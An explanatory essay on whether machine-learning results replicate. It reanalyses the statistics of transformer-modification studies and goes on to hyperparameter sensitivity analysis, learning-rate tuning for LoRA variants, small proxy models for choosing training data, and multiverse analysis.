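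A supplementary experiment suggests that a modification's benefit might depend on a detail of the baseline. Sharing one table of word vectors between two parts of the model lowered the final loss by 0.011 in the main comparison, but raised it by 0.006 when the researchers changed how the baseline represents the positions of words. Each figure comes from a single full-length run, so the reversal may be noise, but even a small interaction of this kind could reverse a published improvement.

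### The 2026 update and its noise floor

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer modifications and larger models. They tested 19 modifications (their count of 20 methods includes the baseline). Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens. The score was the average accuracy on 12 benchmarks, including common-sense questions, school science and predicting the last word of a passage. The baseline already used SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, two small changes from the 2021 study that had become part of the standard design. Their adoption is good evidence that they generalise.

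To measure how much scores vary between runs, Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline with three random seeds. It scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, with a mean of 48.29% and a sample standard deviation of about 0.21 percentage points.

A z-score is a modification's gap from the baseline, measured in standard deviations. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, scored 49.22%, so its z-score is (49.22 − 48.29)/0.208 = 4.47. Zhao and colleagues' first threshold was a z-score of 2 in either direction, which noise alone would exceed about one time in 20 if the standard deviation were known exactly. By this rule, six modifications were better than the baseline, six were worse, and seven were indistinguishable from it.

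A noise floor reflects only what varies between repeat runs. The paper's main text says each seed also changed the order of the training data, but an appendix says the order stayed fixed. If it stayed fixed, the floor leaves out one source of variation and may be too low.

Zhao and colleagues also retrained the baseline on a different make of chip, and the average score across the twelve benchmarks moved by only 0.01 points. The change was this small partly because gains and losses on individual benchmarks happened to cancel out, with accuracy rising by 2.9 points on one and falling by 2.1 on another.

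### Correcting for 19 comparisons

A p-value is the probability that noise alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Researchers often call a gap significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A useless modification then has a 5% chance of passing a single test. If 19 useless modifications are tested independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^19, or about 62%.

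The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/19 = 0.0026. Multiplying each p-value by 19 and keeping the threshold at 0.05 is equivalent. The correction works because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 0.05. This holds even when the tests are related, as they are here, since all 19 use the same baseline runs. If those runs happened to score low, every modification would look better than it is.

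Softpick's z-score of 4.47 gives a p-value of about 0.000008, or 0.00015 after correction. HybridNorm, which changes where the network normalises its values, has a z-score of 3.19 and a corrected p-value of 0.027. Zhao and colleagues therefore count two significant improvements, along with five significant losses.

### What three runs can establish

These p-values treat the standard deviation of 0.208 as known, but it was estimated from only three runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.11 to 1.3 points. At the upper end of that range, variation between runs could easily produce a gain as large as Softpick's 0.93.

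Student's t-distribution allows for this uncertainty. It has a parameter called the degrees of freedom, which for an estimate from three runs is two. The p-value then has a simple formula:

p = 1 − t/√(t² + 2)

For t = 4.47, this gives 1 − 4.47/4.69 = 0.047. Softpick's uncorrected p-value is thus about 0.05 instead of 0.000008, and multiplying it by 19 gives 0.89. The same calculation for other modifications gives these results:

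| Modification | Score (%) | z-score | Corrected p, noise treated as known | Corrected p, noise estimated from three runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softpick | 49.2 | +4.47 | 0.00015 | 0.89 |
| HybridNorm | 49.0 | +3.19 | 0.027 | 1 |
| LayerScale | 47.4 | −4.42 | 0.00018 | 0.90 |
| HyperConnections | 46.3 | −9.79 | below 0.0001 | 0.20 |
| AttnRes | 42.2 | −29.47 | below 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| SSMax | 42.1 | −29.94 | below 0.0001 | 0.02 |
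| Sigmoid attention | 32.2 | −77.68 | below 0.0001 | 0.003 |

Neither improvement survives, and only three of the five losses do. Even this is slightly generous, because the baseline's average is also an estimate. Accounting for that uncertainty raises Softpick's uncorrected p-value to 0.06. It also means that the first threshold, a z-score beyond 2, would flag more than one in five useless modifications, or about four out of 19.

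Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that three runs are few, and they offer a second test for Softpick, which they also trained with three seeds. They compare the two sets of runs directly with Welch's t-test, which gives a p-value of 0.0053. They argue that this test needs no correction for the number of methods. But they gave Softpick the extra runs because it was the strongest modification of its type, so it had already been selected from many. Multiplying the p-value by 19 to correct for this gives 0.10, above the threshold.

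A less strict analysis is also defensible. The baseline, Softpick and QK-Norm each had three runs, with fairly similar spreads. If their true spreads are equal, one can pool them into a single noise estimate with six degrees of freedom, which gives corrected p-values of about 0.01 for Softpick and 0.25 for HybridNorm. All three Softpick runs also beat all three baseline runs. Softpick's gain is probably real, but its significance depends on how one estimates the noise. HybridNorm had only one run at this size, and the evidence for its gain is weak with either estimate.

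The number of demonstrated improvements thus falls from two to one or none. This mainly shows how little the experiment could detect, so it adds little support to the headline that most modifications don't transfer. With two degrees of freedom, a modification would need to differ from the baseline by more than 19 standard deviations, or about four points, to pass the corrected threshold, and nobody expects that much from a small change to an attention head. The data are equally consistent with many of these modifications doing nothing and with several of them adding half a point.

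More seeds would help a great deal. One test that assumes nothing about the shape of the noise is to check whether every run of the new method beats every run of the baseline. With three runs each, there are 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups of three, and two of these completely separate the high scores from the low ones. Chance alone would therefore produce a complete separation, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time. With six runs each, the probability falls to 2 in 924, or about 0.2%, which is low enough to remain statistically significant after correction for 19 tests.

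### The check at 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues then trained 12 of the modifications and a baseline at 3 billion parameters, with the same settings. Three of the modifications diverged, meaning that training broke down and produced no usable model. One of these was HybridNorm, even though the smaller experiment had supported using it. It diverged with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to normalising after each MLP, which is known to make deep networks unstable, and their larger model had 28 layers instead of 24.

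The rest of the check is more favourable to the modifications than the paper's title suggests. Seven modifications that had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters also trained successfully at 3 billion, and all seven beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The largest gain came from a combination of QK-Norm and GeGLU whose gain in the smaller model had been within the noise.

Each of these seven results comes from a single run, and all are compared with the same baseline run. If that baseline run scored unusually low, all seven gains are too large. But its score would have to be about 0.9 points too low, more than four times the standard deviation measured at the smaller size, to account for even the smallest gain. Unless the noise is much greater in larger models, at least some of these modifications probably do help. Two more baseline runs would have made this much clearer.

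### When the loss barely moves

Zhao and colleagues chose benchmark accuracy as their main measure because the loss can miss serious damage. Their results include two clear cases:

| Model | Loss on held-out text | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.3 |
| Sigmoid attention | 2.547 | 32.2 |
| SSMax | 2.563 | 42.1 |
| AttnRes | 2.817 | 42.2 |

A transformer normally uses the softmax function to turn an attention head's scores into weights that sum to one. Sigmoid attention weights each token separately, with no fixed sum, and SSMax rescales the scores before applying softmax. Both raised the loss by only 2–3% over the baseline, but accuracy fell by 16 points with sigmoid attention and by 6 with SSMax. AttnRes, which changes how the outputs of different layers combine, reduced accuracy about as much as SSMax but raised the loss by 13%. Comparing losses alone would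 have made SSMax look nearly harmless and AttnRes much worse.

In a similar case from the 2021 study, a modification called transparent attention had almost exactly the same loss as the baseline early in training and a loss only 2% higher at the end. But after further training, it scored 54.3 on language understanding, compared with 71.7 for the baseline.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that sigmoid attention stops a head from concentrating on a single token. On the benchmark that asks for the last word of a passage, which often requires finding one earlier word, accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero. That fall explains only 3.5 points of the 16-point drop in the average across twelve benchmarks. The other eleven would need to have lost about 14 points each on average to explain the rest, but the paper reports losses of only 3 to 8.

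### Same name, different method

Another possible explanation is that Zhao and colleagues tested a different form of sigmoid attention from the published one. In Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, a token with score u in a text of n tokens gets this weight:

e^u / (e^u + n)

The re-implementation instead computes the sigmoid of the score, which is always below 1, and divides it by n. With n = 1,024 and a high score of u = 10, the published formula gives a weight of 0.96, while the re-implementation gives about 0.001. No score can raise the re-implementation's weight above 1/1,024. An attention head would therefore pass on very little information from any single token, unless other weights in the network grew to compensate. Ramapuram and colleagues found that the published version matched softmax on language, images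 and speech, as long as the attention outputs were not too large at the start of training.

Dividing by n might also explain why the problem barely showed in the loss. Training and validation both used sequences of 1,024 tokens, but many benchmark questions are far shorter. If the code divides by the actual length, a head's weights on a 100-token question could be about ten times as large as any the later layers received in training. SSMax also depends on the length. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this possibility, but measuring the loss on short passages would be an easy way to do so.

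The gain that Zhao and colleagues found at 1.2 billion parameters can't confirm an earlier claim that softpick improves accuracy at this size, because they tested a different function. *Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) describes a function that gives a token no weight if its score is zero or less, so a head can switch itself off completely. Zhao and colleagues' code applies ordinary softmax, subtracts 1/n from each of the n weights and sets negative results to zero, so a head can switch off only if all the weights are equal. Zuhri and colleagues found that their own function roughly matched softmax at 340 million parameters but lowered accuracy by about 2.5 to 6 points on four benchmarks at 1.8 billion.

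The published HybridNorm design normalises the query, key and value vectors inside each attention head. *HybridNorm* (Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats the arrangement that Zhao and colleagues used as a separate variant, which did slightly worse than the final design in the paper's ablation. The final design also trained stably with 29 layers, though in a much narrower model of 543 million parameters. The failure at 3 billion parameters is therefore a reason for caution about the variant, but it does not show whether the published design would have failed too.

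These differences support the 2021 conjecture in a way Zhao and colleagues didn't intend. Changing a few symbols in a formula can determine whether a method works, and a failed re-implementation may be weak evidence about the original. Asking the inventors to check the code, as Narang and colleagues did, would probably have caught some of the differences.

The results may also depend on the settings, because Zhao and colleagues retuned none of the methods. They reasoned that tuning each one separately would make the comparison less controlled. Their results therefore show the effect of adding a modification to an existing recipe and changing nothing else. LayerScale, for example, multiplies each layer's output by a learned factor that starts at 0.0001, and it may have needed a different starting value. HybridNorm might train at 3 billion parameters with a lower learning rate. The comparison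 is useful to the many engineers who try modifications without retuning, but it can't show that a method wouldn't help under settings that suit it.

### Why rankings often do replicate

Hardt takes a more favourable view of how well machine-learning results replicate. Accuracy figures often do not replicate from one dataset to another, but model rankings largely do, so Hardt regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

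The best evidence comes from image classification. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and by 3–15% on CIFAR-10, but models that had done better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones, by an even wider margin. *ImageNot* (2024) used a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. The important ImageNet architectures, trained from scratch on this dataset, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

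These findings are compatible with the transformer studies, mainly because the gaps between models differ in size. The famous ImageNet designs were often several points apart, whereas most of the newer transformer modifications are within a point of their baseline. If each run has a standard deviation of 0.208 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.208 × √2 = 0.29 points. If one model is truly 3 points better than another, a single run of each will practically never reverse the order. If it is only 0.2 points better, the order will be wrong about one time in four.

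The image studies also changed the data, while the transformer studies changed the code. Many groups had already used the well-known image designs before researchers compared them on new datasets, so they had probably abandoned designs that worked in only one codebase. A newly published modification hasn't yet gone through that selection.

Hardt doesn't extend the claim about stable rankings to current multi-task benchmarks for language models. Some models trained on more test-like material than others, and some ways of combining tasks let adding a weak model change the order of the top models. Neither problem explains why the modifications changed places between 1.2 and 3 billion parameters, because all the models at a given size trained on the same text, and a plain average of a model's own accuracies doesn't depend on which other models are compared. Noise and the change in size are more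 likely causes.

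## Does the conclusion depend on how the hyperparameters were set?

The two transformer studies ran almost every method with shared settings, so some of the methods that failed may only have needed a different learning rate. A sensitivity analysis can check this by changing the hyperparameters to see whether the same method still performs best. These analyses usually change one setting at a time, which can miss the effects that reverse a comparison.

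### Varying one setting at a time

Suppose researchers train two methods at two learning rates and get these scores:

| | Low learning rate | High learning rate | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Method B | 74 | 78 | 76 |
| Average | 77 | 74 | 75.5 |

A one-at-a-time analysis starts from one combination, say A at the low learning rate, which scores 80, and makes each change separately. Switching to B lowers the score by 6 points, and raising the learning rate lowers it by 10. If these effects added up, making both changes would give 80 − 6 − 10 = 64. The actual score is 78, but the researchers never test that combination, so they miss an interaction of 14 points. If they had started from B at the high rate, they would have found that switching to A lowers the score by 8 points, and they would have preferred B.

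The problem gets worse as the number of settings grows. With ten hyperparameters and three values for each, a one-at-a-time analysis tries only 21 of the 59,049 combinations. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, explain the problem geometrically. If the range of each setting is one side of a cube and the starting point is the centre, changing one setting moves the analysis towards the middle of a face. All the points tried therefore lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, which in ten dimensions fills only 0.25% of the cube's volume.

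Changing one setting at a time is adequate for a linear model, where a change has the same effect wherever it starts. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and could confirm that the model was linear in only about 7% of them, yet around a third of the papers used one-at-a-time methods. These methods are appealing partly because their results are easy to interpret. Apart from noise, any change in the score must come from the one setting that changed, but the result holds only for the chosen starting point.

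### Splitting up the variance

Variance-based sensitivity analysis varies all the settings at once and works out how much of the spread in the scores comes from each. It measures the spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For the four scores above, the variance is (4.5² + 5.5² + 1.5² + 2.5²)/4 = 14.75.

The two standard measures are called Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, give the formulas for a score y and a factor x_i, where x_~i means all the factors except x_i:

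S_i = Var( E[y | x_i] ) / Var(y)

T_i = E[ Var(y | x_~i) ] / Var(y)

The first-order index, S_i, measures how much the average score changes with the factor. The methods average 75 and 76, each half a point from the overall mean, so the choice of method accounts for a variance of 0.5² = 0.25. The learning rates average 77 and 74, which gives 1.5² = 2.25. The other 12.25 is interaction:

14.75 = 0.25 + 2.25 + 12.25

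The total index, T_i, also includes every interaction that involves the factor. Calculating it for the method means holding the learning rate fixed and measuring how much the score varies between methods. At the low rate, the scores are 80 and 74, with a variance of 9. At the high rate, they are 70 and 78, with a variance of 16. The average variance is 12.5, which is the sum of the method's own effect (0.25) and its interaction with the learning rate (12.25).

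| Factor | First-order index | Total index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method | 0.25/14.75 = 0.02 | 12.5/14.75 = 0.85 |
| Learning rate | 2.25/14.75 = 0.15 | 14.5/14.75 = 0.98 |

The total indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. Someone who saw only the first-order index of 0.02 would conclude that the choice of method hardly matters, but it changes the score by 6 or 8 points, depending on the learning rate. Puy and colleagues recommend using the total index to decide which factors are safe to ignore, because only a total index near zero rules out both a direct effect and interactions. The calculation assumes that the factors vary independently.

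Neither index shows which method is better, because squaring removes the sign, so we have to go back to the scores. A scores 6 points higher than B at the low learning rate, but B scores 8 points higher at the high rate and 1 point higher on average. With each method at its best learning rate, A scores 80 and B scores 78.

### Measuring importance with fewer runs

A full decomposition for ten hyperparameters has 1,023 terms. The total index avoids calculating them all, but the usual sampling method still needs N(k + 2) runs for k factors, where N is the base sample size. With N = 1,000 and ten hyperparameters, that is 12,000 training runs. Machine-learning researchers therefore often use functional ANOVA, which fits a random forest (a predictor that averages many decision trees) to the settings and scores of existing runs, then splits up the variance of the forest's predictions. *Hyperparameter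 Importance Across Datasets* (van Rijn and Hutter, 2017) applied this method to three learning algorithms on 100 datasets. The split takes seconds, but its accuracy depends on how well the forest predicts the scores.

Van Rijn and Hutter also point out a flaw in a more intuitive check, which is to fix one hyperparameter, tune the rest and see how much the score drops. If the fixed value happens to be a good default, the score barely drops, and an important hyperparameter looks unimportant. They therefore fixed each numeric hyperparameter at each of ten values across its range and averaged the results.

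All these measures depend on the range of settings. Suppose the researchers add a third learning rate, so high that training collapses and both methods score 10. The total variance rises from 14.75 to about 963, and the method's total index falls from 0.85 to less than 0.01, even though the comparison at the two sensible learning rates hasn't changed. *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019) reports a real case, in which each individual hyperparameter seemed to have very little importance because a few combinations with very high errors dominated the variance.

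One remedy is to measure importance only among the best-performing settings. Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe (2026), in *Conditional PED-ANOVA*, extend a fast method for doing this to hyperparameters that exist only under certain choices. For example, the number of layers matters only if the system uses a neural network rather than a decision tree. Without a correction, the method would credit some of the importance of choosing the network to the number of layers. They avoid this by measuring the effect of the number of layers only among the runs that have layers.

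A hyperparameter's importance also depends on what the analysis explains. On one transformer task, *HyperSHAP* (2025) attributed most of the gain in an already tuned configuration to the learning rate. When the analysis instead covered what tuning could contribute, momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) mattered as much as the learning rate, and their contributions overlapped.

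### Fixed or retuned settings

A comparison with fixed settings, as in the transformer studies, shows whether a change helps an existing training recipe. Retuning each variant shows which one can reach the higher score. In the example, an engineer who has to keep the high learning rate should choose B, while a team that will tune whichever method it adopts should choose A. Researchers often confuse the two questions, running a comparison with fixed settings and then claiming to know which method scores higher when tuned.

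This seems to have happened often in research on LoRA, a way to adapt a large language model to a new task that takes little compute. LoRA freezes the model's original weights and trains two small matrices, whose product is added to those weights. The size of these matrices depends on a hyperparameter called the rank. Many papers have proposed improved variants, some with reported gains of 10% or more. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked 64 such papers and found that 46 had used a fixed learning rate. They then compared plain LoRA with nine variants, tuning the learning rate for each.

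One of the variants, PiSSA, starts the two matrices from the largest components of the original weights. These are the accuracies of PiSSA and plain LoRA on mathematics problems, for a model of 1 billion parameters that processed 64 examples per step:

| Learning rate | LoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) | PiSSA's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 | +4.6 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 | +3.1 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 | −1.4 |
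| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 | −4.3 |
| Best for each method | 20.5 | 20.7 | +0.2 |

A paper could report a three-point improvement if it used a learning rate of 0.0002 for both methods, or a four-point loss if it used 0.0011. With tuning, the difference is 0.2 points, well within the standard deviation of about 0.8 across each method's three runs. On a smaller model, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other.

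Lee and colleagues explain the different optimal learning rates by curvature, meaning how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. For a single weight w with loss λw²/2, where λ is the curvature, the slope is λw, so a training step with learning rate η changes w to w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w. If η is greater than 2/λ, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and training diverges. Ten times the curvature therefore lowers this limit by a factor of ten. PiSSA started with about ten times the curvature of plain LoRA and needed a learning rate about ten times lower. The match was weaker for two other variants, which had up to 100 times the curvature but needed a rate only 18 times lower.

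None of the variants tested was consistently better than plain LoRA, though the methods did not perform quite equally well. After tuning, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 1.8 points on a 13-billion-parameter model, and it varied with the rank. PiSSA was up to 1.7 points behind plain LoRA at low ranks and 0.3 points ahead at the highest. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge a variant they did not test, LoRA-One, whose developers reported a gain of about 2% after thorough tuning.

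A variant can still be useful even if its best score is no higher. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, PiSSA kept working at a learning rate where each of the other methods collapsed on at least one task. That is an advantage for someone who can't tune, but a comparison of best scores doesn't show it.

### Tuning budgets and search ranges

A fair retuned comparison gives each method a similar tuning budget. Otherwise the method with more attempts has more chances of getting a high score by luck. Suppose a method scores 75 on average at every setting, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs. The best of 25 runs will score about 76. If the baseline gets one run and the new method gets 25, the new method will appear to be about a point better even if the two are identical. Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the settings on separate validation data, then running the chosen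 settings again with new seeds and reporting only those runs.

Equal tuning budgets aren't enough if the search range suits one method better. Suppose a team tries the same six learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.0002, for both LoRA and PiSSA. PiSSA would win by 3.2 points, with a best score of 20.7 against LoRA's 17.5. If the range started at 0.00063 instead, LoRA would win by 1.4 points. In both cases, the best rate lies at the edge of the range, which suggests that the search should continue beyond it. Readers can check for this only if the paper reports the range and the scores across it. Lee and colleagues found that many of the LoRA papers that did tune hyperparameters reported only the final score.

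When a team can't tune every hyperparameter, the learning rate is usually the best one to tune first. For PiSSA, trying three batch sizes (the number of examples per step) at a fixed learning rate of 0.00002 gave at most 16.1%, while tuning the learning rate at any one of those batch sizes gave about 20.6%.

Even a careful search can leave out a hyperparameter that decides the result. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues repeated a well-known comparison of training algorithms on CIFAR-10 images. The original researchers had tuned each algorithm's learning rate but left the other settings of one algorithm, Adam, at their defaults, and Adam did worse than plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). When Cooper and colleagues also tuned Adam's ε, a small constant that most people never change, the difference disappeared. Adam divides each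 weight's step by the recent size of its gradient plus ε. If ε is large enough, it dominates this sum and Adam behaves much like SGD with momentum, so a wide enough search should find settings at which Adam does about as well.

A significance test wouldn't have revealed the problem, because its p-value accounts for variation between runs but not for the researchers' choice of which settings to search. Cooper and colleagues propose a stricter standard, based on an imaginary demon that can run any permitted search within a limited computing budget and hide some of the results. Under this standard, researchers should conclude that A beats B only if the demon couldn't produce results that support the opposite conclusion. In the two-method example, the demon could make B win by searching only the high learning rate. To rule this out, the researchers would have to say in advance which searches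 are permitted. The standard protects against contradictory conclusions within the budget, but a conclusion that meets it could still be false.

### Choosing training data with small models

The same confusion between fixed and retuned settings affects how AI companies choose training data. A data recipe specifies which sources to include, how strictly to filter them and how many duplicates to remove. To save computation, a data team typically trains a small proxy model on each recipe, with identical hyperparameters, and recommends the winner. Another team then tunes the hyperparameters of the large model to suit the chosen recipe. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that the proxy should therefore predict which recipe will be best after tuning:

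best recipe = argmin over D of [ min over λ of L(D, λ) ]

Here D is a recipe, λ is a choice of hyperparameters, and L is the large model's loss on validation text.

They tested this with 23 recipes. Ten were different mixtures of the sources in the Pile, a large text collection, and three were established web datasets (C4, DCLM and RefinedWeb). Six combined higher- and lower-quality web text in different proportions, and four removed repetitive text from DCLM more strictly. The proxies had 70 to 125 million parameters, and the two main target models had 774 million and 1 billion. For the targets, they searched all 72 combinations of six learning rates, four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay (which shrinks the weights during training). The whole project took more than 20,000 training runs.

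Fixed settings were unreliable even when model size stayed the same. At one ordinary learning rate, a 125-million-parameter proxy did better with DCLM than with a more strictly filtered version, both in validation loss and in average accuracy on five benchmarks. At a slightly higher rate, it did better with the stricter version on both measures. In another test, on a 1-billion-parameter model, a mixture with 70% higher-quality text looked best at a learning rate of 0.003. After tuning, its loss was more than 0.05 higher than the 50:50 mixture's.

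#### Why the ranking flips

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by approximating the effect of one training step with a Taylor expansion. For a learning rate η, the change in validation loss is roughly:

ΔL ≈ −ηa + (η²/2)b

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. The alignment, a, measures how well the gradient on the training data agrees with the gradient on the validation data. The curvature term, b, measures how sharply the validation loss bends in the direction of the step. When the learning rate η is very low, η² is tiny, so the recipe with the better alignment performs better. At a higher learning rate, the curvature can outweigh the difference in alignment.

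For example, let recipe 1 have a = 5 and b = 40, and let recipe 2 have a = 4 and b = 10. The loss falls by this much in one step:

| Learning rate | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.050 − 0.002 = 0.048 | 0.040 − 0.0005 = 0.0395 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 |

The order changes where the two reductions are equal, at η = 2(5 − 4)/(40 − 10) = 0.067.

#### A very small learning rate

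Wang and colleagues' remedy is to train the proxies with a learning rate of about 0.00001 to 0.000001, instead of a typical 0.0003. The proxies learn slowly and end up as poor models, but the data team only needs to know how they rank against each other.

To compare rankings, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a recipe's places in the two rankings, and there are n recipes with no ties, the formula is:

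ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

At standard learning rates, the proxies' ranking of the recipes had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from the tuned 774-million-parameter model. With small enough rates, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three families of proxy, and it was above 0.95 between the 125-million-parameter proxy and the tuned 1-billion-parameter model. For 23 recipes, a correlation of 0.75 means that a recipe is typically out of place by nearly five positions, and 0.95 means about two. If the team tried only the proxies' top few recipes on the large model, using standard rates for the proxies could raise the large model's validation loss by more than 0.25. With very small rates, the increase was close to zero.

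The small learning rate also made the rankings less sensitive to the seed and to other settings. Correlations stayed above 0.90 across the batch sizes and weight decays tested. Correlations were above 0.95 after about 27% of the training steps, so a data team could save computation by stopping early.

#### Why it might work, and where it might not

The Taylor expansion explains why a small learning rate gives a stable ranking, but not why that ranking should match the ranking after tuning. The largest reduction a recipe can achieve in one step is a²/(2b), which depends on curvature as well as alignment. In the numerical example, this is 0.31 for recipe 1 and 0.80 for recipe 2. A researcher who compared the recipes at the very small rate would therefore choose recipe 1, even though recipe 2 is much better after tuning.

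Wang and colleagues also suggest that alignment reflects how similar the training text is to the validation text, which limits how well a model can do however much it is tuned. In an experiment that supports this, a ranking by alignment alone had a correlation of about 0.88 with the tuned large model, even at learning rates where the ranking by the proxy's actual loss did much worse. Wang and colleagues prove that a small enough learning rate gives the right order for random-feature models, a simple kind of network that trains only its last layer. The proof requires a wide network, long training and a learning rate that is not too small for the number of steps. Transformers train all their layers, so the evidence for them comes mainly from experiments.

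The largest target had about 1 billion parameters, only eight times as many as the 125-million-parameter proxy and far fewer than current commercial models have. All the runs used each piece of text only once, so the results may not apply when a company repeats scarce data. Nearly tied recipes are also difficult to compare because they need a lower learning rate, and rounding errors erase the updates if the rate is too low. The paper's estimate of the highest usable learning rate is proportional to the smallest difference in alignment between any two recipes.

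The remedy of using a low learning rate is also specific to comparisons of data. Two data recipes start from the same model and use the same training procedure, so a low rate slows both in much the same way. The LoRA results show why the remedy would be risky for comparing methods. At a learning rate of 0.000011, PiSSA scored 11.1% and plain LoRA 6.9%, although their tuned scores were almost equal. PiSSA changes the curvature at the start of training, which lets it learn faster than LoRA at a low rate.

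## What happens when all the reasonable choices are varied together?

Besides setting hyperparameters, researchers decide which examples to discard, what to do with doubtful labels and how to split the data, and another team could reasonably have decided differently. A multiverse analysis repeats the study under every reasonable combination of these choices, or a sample of those combinations, and reports all the outcomes instead of one.

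### From a list of decisions to a curve

Suppose a team reports that its new fracture detector is 1.9 points more accurate than an older one. To run a multiverse analysis, the team first lists the decisions that led to this figure. Here there are three: whether to keep blurred X-rays, how to count X-rays on which radiologists disagreed, and what image resolution to use. The team then lists the defensible options for each decision. With two options each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, known as universes. The team removes any combination that contradicts itself, reruns the whole comparison in each of the others, and sorts the results:

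| New detector's lead | Disputed X-rays | Resolution | Blurred X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.2 | No fracture | Low | Keep |
| −0.9 | No fracture | Low | Drop |
| −0.6 | No fracture | High | Keep |
| −0.3 | No fracture | High | Drop |
| +1.0 | Fracture | Low | Keep |
| +1.3 | Fracture | Low | Drop |
| +1.6 | Fracture | High | Keep |
| +1.9 | Fracture | High | Drop |

This table is a small version of a specification curve, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson introduced in *Specification Curve* (2015). The full version is a chart with two panels. The upper panel plots the estimates from lowest to highest, usually with confidence intervals, and the lower panel marks the options behind each estimate, so readers can see which options cluster at either end.

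In the example, the new detector leads whenever disputed X-rays count as fractures and trails otherwise. The other two decisions change the size of the gap but never the winner. The reported lead of 1.9 points was the highest of the eight results. The average lead, 0.35 points, would also be misleading, because none of the eight results is close to it.

### The original example from psychology

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency* by re-examining a study of whether women's religious and political views vary with the menstrual cycle. The original researchers had sampled 275 women and found that, when most fertile, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012).

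Steegen et al. identified five decisions the original researchers had made in preparing the data, such as which days of the menstrual cycle to count as fertile. Most of the alternative options came from the same researchers' other papers. Of the 180 possible combinations, 60 were inconsistent. Only 7 of the remaining 120 (about 6%) gave a p-value below 0.05, close to what chance alone would produce on average. In a second study of 502 women, 88 of 210 combinations (42%) were significant.

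The analysis also showed that the question about relationships needed fixing. One answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. In the second study, the finding on social attitudes was nearly always significant if women who gave this answer counted as single, and never if they counted as being in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed the need to choose how to classify them and cut the two multiverses to 40 and 70 combinations. Steegen et al. call this "deflating" the multiverse. Preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before seeing the data, doesn't deflate the multiverse, because it fixes one combination and leaves the others unexamined.

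### Mapping a space too large to search

In machine learning, many choices are continuous, so nobody can run every combination. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the outcome at untried settings from the outcomes at nearby ones and how uncertain each estimate is. They first trained models at settings spread evenly over the space and fitted the Gaussian process to the scores. They then chose the next batch of settings to reduce the total uncertainty as much as possible, and repeated the process.

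Ordinary hyperparameter tuning concentrates on the most promising settings, which can give a distorted picture of where the good settings are. When Bell and colleagues tuned two hyperparameters of a simple cancer classifier, the good settings seemed to lie in one small region. When they explored the whole space with the same number of runs, they found a long plateau on which almost any value of one hyperparameter worked if the other changed to match.

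#### Adam and SGD

Their first case study returned to the dispute over whether plain SGD with momentum beats Adam on CIFAR-10 images. They varied the learning rate from 0.0001 to 1 and Adam's ε from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴, and measured the difference in test accuracy at each point. SGD did better at learning rates between 0.001 and roughly 0.3. (The paper gives the upper limit as 10^(1/2), which is outside the range searched and probably a misprint for 10^(−1/2).) Adam did better below that range and apparently above it, where the estimates were less certain. The total sensitivity index was 0.996 for the learning rate and 0.008 for ε.

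Both algorithms used the same learning rate at every point, so the size of the region where SGD does better doesn't show which is better after tuning. Bell and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm may make little difference to the final error if the learning rate is suitable.

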